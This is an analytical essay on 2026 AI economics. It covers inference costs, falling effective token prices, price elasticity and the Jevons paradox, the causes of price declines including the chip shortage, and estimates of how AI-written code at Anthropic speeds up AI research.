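The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the shift towards longer reasoning imposes a lasting cost on users. A developer can spread the one-off cost of training over everyone who uses the model. If training costs $100 million and customers run a billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each, and a second billion tasks would cut that to 5 cents. Inference has to be paid for on every task, so if a hard task needs $5 of inference, the billionth such task also needs $5.

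Ord worries that developers increasingly gain ability through inference. Reinforcement learning helps mainly by making outputs longer, so a buyer gets the benefit only by paying for the extra tokens. More reinforcement learning by itself seems to help much less. Ord compared two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times more.

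In a February 2026 reply, Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that more inference is often better value than more reinforcement learning, but disputed that the burden lasts, because models come to need fewer tokens for the same result. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, though it did so in just eight months.

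Denain estimated that prices generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the fast end of that range, if copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the price could fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At about fivefold a year, the rate in the FrontierMath case, the job would cost $2,000 after two years.

Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, Ord had few data points, and better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more productive. In one comparison Denain cited, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in computing power, although at a far smaller scale than o1.

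The two arguments mostly concern different buyers. Ord describes the first row of the table above, and Denain describes the third. Denain is right that no particular ability stays expensive for long, at least on benchmarks, which Denain agrees can overstate the abilities of distilled models. But a buyer who always wants abilities close to the newest never pays the lower price. Such buyers include AI companies, which want their best models for their own research.

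### What firms paid in 2026

The effective price, which is total spending divided by tokens used, reflects discounts that list prices leave out. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates it from its customers' bills. In April 2026, those customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.42 for GPT-5.5, far below list prices.

Effective prices then fell steeply. The first figure in the table below comes from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The two October figures come from Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026), which reports an updated Ramp index and an index from the data company Silicon Data.

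| Index | Peak per million tokens | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, as of September | $1.15 in March | $0.68 | 41% |
| Ramp, as of October | $1.22 in late February | about $0.63 | 48% |
| Silicon Data, as of October | $2.07 in late May | about $0.95 | 54% |

Ramp's two peaks differ, probably because Ramp revises its figures as late transactions come in. The fall continued into November, when Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported a further one-month drop of 21% in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

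Cuts in list prices were one cause. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic announced cuts in August. The news site Forkast reports that Anthropic reduced the price of reading cached tokens from $1.00 to $0.25 per million when it announced Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* lists Google as well among the companies that cut or froze prices within a six-week period.

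Customers also switched to cheaper models. Between early August and early September, the most advanced models' share of the tokens in Ramp's data fell from 53% to 45%. Some firms had made a mid-priced model the default for all employees. Such switches lower the average price paid even if no seller changes its prices. Because buyers get a less capable model, this decrease shouldn't count as a fall in the price of a given quality.

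Caching has a similar effect. An agent on a long job rereads the same text many times, so many of its tokens qualify for the lower cached rate. If a model's price is $5 per million new input tokens and 50 cents per million cached ones, the average is $2.75 when half the tokens are cached. If agents raise the cached share to 90%, the average drops to 95 cents, a fall of about 65%, though neither rate has changed. The total bill for the job may still rise because the agent uses so many more tokens.

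#### Why list prices looked flat in the first half of the year

Comparing the same dates removes most of the apparent conflict between these falls and Zhu's quality-adjusted index of list prices, which hardly moved between January and July 2026. The data firm YipitData, which tracks both large companies and OpenRouter's users, found that effective prices fell only 6% between the start of the year and the end of May. Silicon Data's index was still at its peak in late May.

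Much of the fall in Ramp's data also came after Zhu's series ends. Roytburg reports that between August 1 and early September, the effective price fell 38% for OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic, to 90 cents. These declines probably account for about half or more of the 41% drop since March. The rest could have come from switching and caching, which don't affect an equally weighted index of list prices.

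Measuring from a peak also makes a price fall look faster than the longer trend. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) put the effective price at $10 per million tokens in spring 2024 and $2.50 in March 2025. If those figures are comparable with the later ones, the price fell from $2.50 to $0.68 in the 18 months to September 2026, or about 0.87 log points a year. That is faster than Zhu's 0.51 but much slower than the 2.6 that Epoch AI found for reaching a fixed benchmark score. A slower fall than Epoch AI's is expected because customers keep moving to better models.

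### Total spending and the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after better steam engines had reduced the amount needed for each job. People who expect AI spending to keep rising often cite this effect, now called the Jevons paradox. For example, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls the growth in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action" (Fortune, 2026).

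Whether the paradox applies depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, use is proportional to the price raised to the power −ε. Spending is price times use, so it is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − ε. The table shows what happens when the price halves.

| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
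|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 41% | falls 29% |
| 1.0 | doubles | stays the same |
| 1.5 | rises 183% | rises 41% |

Use rises in every row, so growing use of AI is not evidence of the paradox. Spending rises only if the elasticity is above one. When the price falls because each task needs less computing power, the total computing power used also rises only above that threshold.

#### Estimates of the elasticity

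The best available estimates of how buyers respond to price come from Demirer and colleagues. Better models cost more and also attract more users, which can make buyers look indifferent to price. To avoid this problem, the researchers studied open-weight models that several companies host. Because the model is the same on every host, they could compare how many tokens each host sold as its price changed relative to the others.

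With no correction for differences between models, the estimated elasticity was 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred version also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity, and gave 1.11. The margin of error on that figure runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the data cannot show which side of one the true value is on. (The study also uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but the elasticities come from OpenRouter alone.)

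Even an elasticity of 1.11 between hosts would imply a lower one for the whole market. When one host cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more tokens, some of the extra tokens go to customers who switched from other hosts. If all of them did, total use would not rise. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly on price, so some of the measured response doesn't reflect buyers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably does not hold in the short run. They leave open a long-run effect, since firms take time to decide what to use AI for.

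*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, reports a much lower figure. A 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate compares different models without correcting for quality, and an expensive model may sell well because it is good. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if all models became cheaper.

#### The spending record

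Spending rose sharply before it slowed. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Uber used up its AI budget for 2026 in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, then questioned whether the money had been well spent.

Cheaper tokens cannot explain most of that growth. The effective price in Ramp's data roughly halved between early 2025 and early 2026. For that fall to raise spending 13-fold on its own, the elasticity would have to be above four, far higher than any of the estimates. Better models, especially coding agents, are a more likely cause because they gave firms a reason to buy AI for work it could not do before. In Ramp's October 2026 data, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

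Fortune's evidence for the paradox has a different problem. The magazine reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing Silicon Data's "Token Expenditure Index". But the index tracks the average price paid per token, as Phillips explains, so its doubling meant that tokens had become more expensive, whereas the paradox requires prices to fall. By October the index had fallen back by more than half, and Ramp's data show business spending at a new high that month.

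The later part of 2026 is a better test, because prices fell sharply while firms were already using capable agents. In August and September, token use by Ramp's customers kept rising but their spending stayed flat. In October, spending grew by 1.65% as the price per token continued to fall. An elasticity of one would produce roughly this pattern. However, use was probably also growing because more firms adopted AI and new models came out, so the response to price alone may have been weaker.

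EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) describes a similar month using data from a different source, which it doesn't name. The average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. Taken at face value, those changes imply an elasticity of about 1.2. But the article also reports higher use of two low-cost Chinese models, and a shift toward cheaper models lowers the average price even if no model's price changes. Spending in this data grew 40% in October, compared with 1.65% in Ramp's, so the two sources cover different customers.

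Ramp's totals also depend on a small number of buyers. About 1% of its business customers account for 80% of what its customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. If a few large technology companies set budgets, total spending could stay flat for a couple of months even while thousands of smaller firms found new uses for cheaper AI.

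There are some signs of such uses. Customer service teams' share of spending in Ramp's data rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects this kind of work to rely on cheaper, faster models. The full job in the DANDI project also went ahead only after the price dropped. If many firms are holding projects back until prices fall, the elasticity over several years could be well above the day-to-day elasticity that Demirer and colleagues measured.

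So far, cheaper AI has not always raised total spending, and it is uncertain whether it usually does. The large increases in spending in 2025 came mostly from new abilities and new customers. This matters to AI companies because they count on customers' spending to help pay for chips. With a price elasticity of demand near one, a price cut increases use but hardly raises revenue.

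## Why prices fall and how long the causes can last

The price of a task done by AI is the product of four quantities:

price per task = tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) splits the price of a token along similar lines, into the size of the model, the number of operations per weight and the cost of each operation. Better software mostly reduces the first two, and cheaper chips reduce the third. Competition also lowers prices. Forecasters need to know which of these causes is lowering prices, because some can continue for years while others run out after one large cut.

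### How much each cause contributes

Open-weight prices stay close to running costs, so researchers can use them to remove the effect of shrinking margins. Suppose a closed model costs its developer $2 per million tokens to run and sells for $10. A year later, the running cost is $1 and competition has forced the price down to $2. The price has fallen fivefold, with a factor of 2 coming from technology and a factor of 2.5 from lost margin. The price of an equally efficient open-weight model would have fallen only from about $2 to about $1.

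Gundlach and colleagues applied this reasoning to their benchmark prices. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all the best-value models and 4.6-fold among the open-weight ones. The ratio of these two rates, 1.15, is their measure of market forces. They then divided 4.6 by 1.43, their figure for yearly hardware improvement, and attributed the remaining factor of 3.22 to algorithms.

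| Cause | GPQA Diamond, factor per year | AIME, factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Market forces | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithms account for about 70% of the fall on the science exam and just under half on the mathematics exam, measured in log points. "Algorithms" here means every technical improvement outside the hardware, including better training data.

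The 3.22 estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and it covers only the models that offered the best value when they came out. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which means no measurable progress. The large market factor on AIME may not be all margin. If closed developers improved faster at mathematics than open ones did, the calculation would include their technical lead in the market factor.

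The hardware figure matters less. It comes from an Epoch AI estimate of about 30% a year, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as a 30% fall in cost. If performance per dollar rises 30% a year instead, the hardware factor is 1.3 and the algorithmic factor becomes 3.5. With Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 1.49, the algorithmic factor becomes 3.1.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* breaks down the fall in prices differently, with hardware contributing almost nothing (−0.9%) and a residual accounting for 103.7%. The paper attributes the residual to software and model design. But a residual is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, so in a study based on prices it probably includes thinner margins too. The paper's trend lines also explain only 3% to 31% of the variation in prices, depending on the class of model. The paper supports the view that hardware was the smaller cause, but it does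 little to separate the effect of software from that of competition.

These causes don't fully explain the 13-fold average that Epoch AI found. At the rates in the table, algorithms and hardware together account for a 4.6-fold fall in prices a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.8 unexplained. Some of that could come from shrinking profit margins, and some from faster technical progress in 2026, after the data behind the decomposition end.

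### Cheaper computation

Each new generation of AI chips does more arithmetic per dollar and moves data out of memory faster. Providers pass on part of the saving as they replace old chips. This cause has the longest record, since computing got cheaper for most of the twentieth century. But it is slow compared with the fall in AI prices, because the cost of a calculation falls 1.43-fold a year and so takes almost two years to halve.

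### Smaller models and partly used ones

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's active weights, the ones used for that token, from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic with each. Halving the number of active weights roughly halves this work, so in an earlier analysis Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues treated that number as the most important influence on price.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, is one way to reduce the cost of inference. Those answers are cleaner and more informative than ordinary web text, so the small model can learn more from them with less training. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. Cutting the weights by 40% makes a model only about 40% cheaper to run, but developers now accept much larger reductions in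 size.

Better data works in a similar way. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic text, which other models generate to teach particular skills. Developers can also train a small model for far longer than would be economical if training were the only expense. If a company expects billions of requests, a small saving on each can justify the higher training cost.

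A developer can repeat distillation whenever a better teacher model appears, so distillation can keep lowering the price of each new level of ability. But someone has to pay for the larger teacher model first, and for a fixed level of ability, each round leaves less cost to cut.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the active weights without shrinking the whole network. The developer divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts computation 18-fold. Costs fall by less, because the provider still needs enough memory for all 671 billion. A developer can switch only once from a "dense" model, which uses every weight for every token, to a mixture of experts. Later designs can activate an even smaller share of the weights, but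 developers have already made the easiest gains.

#### A possible minimum size

A model with broad ability may need some minimum number of weights to store its knowledge. If so, the price of general ability would eventually fall only as fast as hardware and serving improved.

The evidence for such a floor is limited. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at moderate and high scores, while dense models were cheapest at the lowest ones. They suggest that dividing the network further stops being useful once each expert falls below a critical size. They also warn that mixture-of-experts models tend to be newer and may have other advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

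Price trends offer indirect evidence of how much further small models can shrink. The price of reaching the lowest GPQA Diamond scores falls only 1.7-fold a year, as one would expect if small models could shrink little further. But Epoch AI's rate for scores first reached two years earlier is still 4.7-fold a year. A limit may already be slowing the decline for the weakest models, but it doesn't yet seem to have stopped the decline for abilities that were new in 2024.

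### Lower precision and better serving

The remaining technical savings come from how a provider runs a finished model.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights as a less precise number, using fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would fill about 1,340 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits they would fill about 335 gigabytes, so the chips would have a quarter as much data to hold and move. The model loses some accuracy, but often only a little. This saving is limited because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1.

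Batching spreads the time spent fetching weights over many users. Suppose fetching them takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic for each user's next token adds 0.1 milliseconds. The table shows the chip time per token as more users share each fetch.

| Users served together | Total time (ms) | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 0.11 |

Serving 50 users in a batch instead of one makes each token over 30 times cheaper. Increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 users cuts the cost by less than another factor of three, and the time per token can't fall below 0.1 however large the batch is. Larger batches also make each user wait longer, so providers have to trade speed against price.

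Caching stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the chip doesn't recompute them for every new token. Once a provider has a cache, further savings depend mainly on how much of customers' text repeats.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses at once, which takes little longer than producing one token itself. If it accepts three guesses on average and adds one token of its own, each pass yields four tokens instead of one. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Speculative decoding and batching both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip fetches weights. A provider with large batches has less idle capacity for checking guesses, so the savings from the two methods don't simply multiply.

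These methods have probably cut the cost of input more than the cost of output, because a model can process a whole document in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. They point out that this difference matters for reinforcement learning and for producing synthetic data, which both need a lot of output.

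Companies rarely publish figures on how efficiently they run their models, so how much each method contributed to the threefold algorithmic gain is unknown. Most of the methods have limits, so a steady threefold improvement requires new ideas to replace those that reach them. Gundlach and colleagues name some candidates, including diffusion language models, which write many tokens in parallel, and designs in which the time to produce the next token does not increase as the text grows.

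### Competition, margins and losses

When a new company offers similar quality for less, existing sellers have to accept lower margins or lose customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates the start of intense price competition to May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its V2 model for 14 cents per million input tokens. That month, OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. The paper's statistical test finds a break in prices at that date, but it can't show that competition caused the break, since both models were also technical advances.

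The market became less concentrated. OpenAI's share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, according to the same paper. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 to 2,086.

Reasoning models provide the clearest sign of a large margin. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and a few months later DeepSeek charged 55 cents for R1, about 27 times less. Some of that gap may reflect higher costs at OpenAI rather than profit. But a seller can't keep that kind of premium when buyers have an alternative, and losing it lowers the price only once.

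#### How much margin is left

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how far margins could still fall. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026 to go public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. That is $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

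If customers kept buying the same amount, Anthropic could halve its prices and its revenue would still only just cover its compute costs. At the average pace reported by Epoch AI, prices halve in about three months.

This ratio includes compute used for training and research, whereas a gross margin is the share of revenue left after only the direct costs of serving customers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure of 85%. If that is the gross margin on serving customers, prices could fall nearly sevenfold before they reached cost. At the 13-fold rate, that fall would take only about nine months, and it would leave nothing to pay for research.

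Margins on this scale are also relevant to the objection that investors' money keeps AI prices artificially low. A developer can charge more for each token than it costs to produce and still lose money overall because it spends so much on new models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter piece by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Those totals don't show whether OpenAI sold tokens below cost.

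The argument that prices are widely subsidized is weaker now, at least for Anthropic, than at the end of 2025, when the company spent more on compute than its customers paid. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its adjusted operating margin at 11% in the third quarter of 2026, and Tully puts it at 10% for the first half of the year. Anthropic seems to have kept its overall margin despite cutting prices in August. But revenue was growing quickly, which spread fixed costs over more sales and could hide a thinner margin on each token.

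Anthropic's contracts could also push prices down. Tully reports commitments of $630 billion for computing capacity, 70% of which the company can't cancel. If demand fell short, Anthropic would be paying for chips it didn't need, and selling tokens at almost any price would be better than leaving the chips idle. Prices could then drop sharply without any technical progress, and recover once the spare capacity was gone.

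### The shortage of chips and memory

The hardware part of the decline partly reversed in 2026. Chips usually get cheaper to rent as they age, but the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip from 2022.

Demand from AI agents was one cause, and the rising price of memory was another. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some data-centre operators then delayed or abandoned their plans, which tightened supply further. By spring, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this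 market because it sells data on it and helps AI companies find chips to rent, but later figures from other sources also show high prices.

In mid-October, an index of H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips have become more expensive too. The spot price of Nvidia's B200 was 28% higher in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices for one-year contracts rose 22% and those for two-year contracts rose 14%. The smaller rise for longer contracts may mean that buyers expect the shortage to ease.

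The chip shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus towards the end of the year. Rental prices were mixed at the end of November. In one week, the implied rental price of a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

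A shortage on this scale can slow the fall in AI prices but probably can't stop it. If chip rents rose from $1.70 to $2.74 in a year, the same computation would cost about 1.6 times as much, though this is only approximate because the two figures come from different indexes. If algorithms still improved 3.2-fold, the cost of a given result would halve over the year. Costs would fall further for developers with long contracts, because their rents wouldn't have risen. According to EconoTimes, chip rents rose in November 2026, the month when a 39% drop in average model prices coincided with a shift to cheaper models.

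The chip shortage limits total AI use more than it limits reductions in the cost of each task, because better software lets each chip do more work without increasing the number of chips.

### The part that AI research produces

The argument that AI speeds up its own development depends on why prices are falling. Chip makers and their suppliers improve the hardware, while competition between sellers reduces margins. AI research directly produces only the algorithmic gains, so only those should speed up when AI does more of the research.

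Margins matter even less inside an AI company, because a developer that runs its model for its own researchers pays the cost of the computation and no markup. If competition forces the developer to halve its prices, its customers can afford twice as many AI workers, but the developer can run no more of them on its chips than before. It can run twice as many if its engineers find a way to produce the same output with half the computation.

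Epoch AI argues that better data, rather than new algorithmic ideas, may account for most of the recent progress in training efficiency, and that some methods save more as developers use more compute. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less training compute than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. A company that kept using the transformer but trained with more compute would therefore appear to make algorithmic progress without discovering anything. These results concern training, and it is unclear how far they apply to the cost of running a model. Savings from distillation can also depend on earlier spending, since a cheap small model often requires someone to have first trained an expensive large one.

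The rate to use in models of acceleration is therefore about threefold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to nearly 7. Even some of that may depend on growing supplies of compute. A forecast that used the 13-fold fall in prices instead would overstate the contribution of AI researchers, because that fall also includes the effects of chip manufacturing and a price war.

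## From faster coding to faster research

The best-documented effect of AI inside AI companies is that their staff produce much more code, but research doesn't necessarily speed up by as much. Three measures help distinguish faster coding from faster AI progress.

- The coding speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the code a person produces per hour.
- The researcher speed-up is the factor by which researchers would have to work faster at everything, including thinking and meetings, to match what AI adds to their output.
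- The AI progress speed-up is the factor by which models improve faster than they would without AI help in research.

A speed-up in coding usually produces a smaller speed-up in research. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four on other work, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The coding then takes half an hour, so the same day's work takes 4.5 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's pace if the mix of work stayed the same. The researcher can gain more by shifting towards work that needs a lot of code, but other limits then appear. Anthropic's staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

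Faster researchers also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they need chips to test their ideas. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests this rough formula:

research and development speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Greenblatt estimates that if researchers worked four times as fast with the same chips, research and development would go about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). He also estimates that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other third from larger training runs, which faster researchers would not affect. AI progress would therefore speed up by a factor of ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. These constants are Greenblatt's judgement rather than measurements. He considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, which would give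 speed-ups of 1.3 and 2.1.

### An estimate from Anthropic's code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of the year as in 2024. The report describes the baseline inconsistently, but this makes little difference because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

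A month later Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for the researcher speed-up. Kwa started from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of research time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa set at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Raising 2.83 to the power 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, gives a factor of 1.77 for research and development as a whole. Kwa stopped there, but Greenblatt's last step would turn 1.77 into an AI progress speed-up of about 1.5, so on these assumptions models would improve about 50% faster.

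The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the researcher speed-up would be 3.22.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and wrote that a fuller analysis should vary it. The same formula gives a researcher speed-up of 1.9 if coding took 30% of research time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

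### Why the answer hardly depends on substitution

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that code and other work have an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly one. They might instead be complements (σ below one), like left and right shoes, so that more code is of little use without more of everything else. Or they might be substitutes (σ above one), like butter and margarine. To cover these cases, Kwa used a more general formula, in which g is the coding speed-up:

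researcher speed-up = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g. But the amount of code a person produces is speed multiplied by time, so

increase in code = g × (share of time spent coding now ÷ share before AI).

Kwa assumed that researchers divide their time to maximize research output. Under that assumption, an eightfold increase in code implies exactly one coding speed-up for each value of σ.

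| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The coding speed-up needed for an eightfold rise in code depends heavily on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, but the researcher speed-up barely changes. If the two are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so the coding speed-up has to be huge. The freed time goes into other work, and at an elasticity of 0.5, researchers get two-thirds more of it done. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. They do much less of the other work, but the extra code makes up for it.

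The two effects happen to cancel almost perfectly at an eightfold increase. Kwa showed that a small change in σ has no effect when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4. At other multiples, the researcher speed-up depends more on σ. If the true increase were 4.4-fold, for example, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 would lower the speed-up from about 2.2 to 2.0. That range is still narrow, so the share of time spent coding before AI is a much larger source of uncertainty than σ.

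Kwa also used the table to argue that coding and other work cannot be very strong complements. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers code more than a hundred times as fast as before and spend under 4% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Anthropic could check this by recording how its researchers spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies keep such records.

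### How much of the extra code is useful

The analysis so far assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written in 2024. Kwa considers several reasons why it might not be.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. METR's early-2025 trial gives some evidence of this. Ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But researchers who produce code this fast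 may stop reading it, and it can then easily become bloated.

People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. METR staff call these "Cadillac tasks", meaning work that people do only because AI has made it quick. In a May note, METR (2026) explained why such tasks inflate estimates of productivity. Suppose that before AI, an engineer produces four documents and four pieces of code a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code, and the engineer produces four documents and eight pieces of code.

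- The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.33.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.5.
- The increase in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times code, it is 1.41.

The gap between these measures widens as AI gets faster at one kind of work. In METR's version of the example, a fivefold coding speed-up gives an overall speed-up of 1.67 for the old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new tasks. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do this. But no one would have spent that long on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's work.

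Kwa's general formula already allows for some of this, because each extra line of code adds less when code is plentiful. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. For instance, if researchers previously spent half their coding time on low-stakes code, an eightfold rise in total code means they now write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. This version gives a researcher speed-up between 2.33 and 2.66, or between 1.84 and 2.08 after also allowing for wordiness.

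Researchers may not divide their time as well as the model assumes. They might spend too much of it coding because working with AI is fun, or because managers notice coding. Kwa thinks this problem probably gets worse as AI gets faster.

The mix of people in the average may also have changed. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. If sales staff started to write small programs, they would pull the average down and hide part of the gain. If occasional contributors stopped, the average would rise even if nobody worked faster. Kwa considers a large effect unlikely. Anthropic's figure also covers engineers who build products for customers as well as people who do research. If product teams produced most of the extra code, the figure would be weak evidence about the pace of research.

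After all these objections, Kwa's central estimate is a researcher speed-up of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that a speed-up of 2 is plausible but thought Kwa read too much into a single metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. The table applies the formulas above to each view, assuming half of research time is spent coding.

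| Assumption | Researcher speed-up | Research and development speed-up | AI progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the extra code is as useful as the old | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Only 2.5 times as much real code (Rush) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

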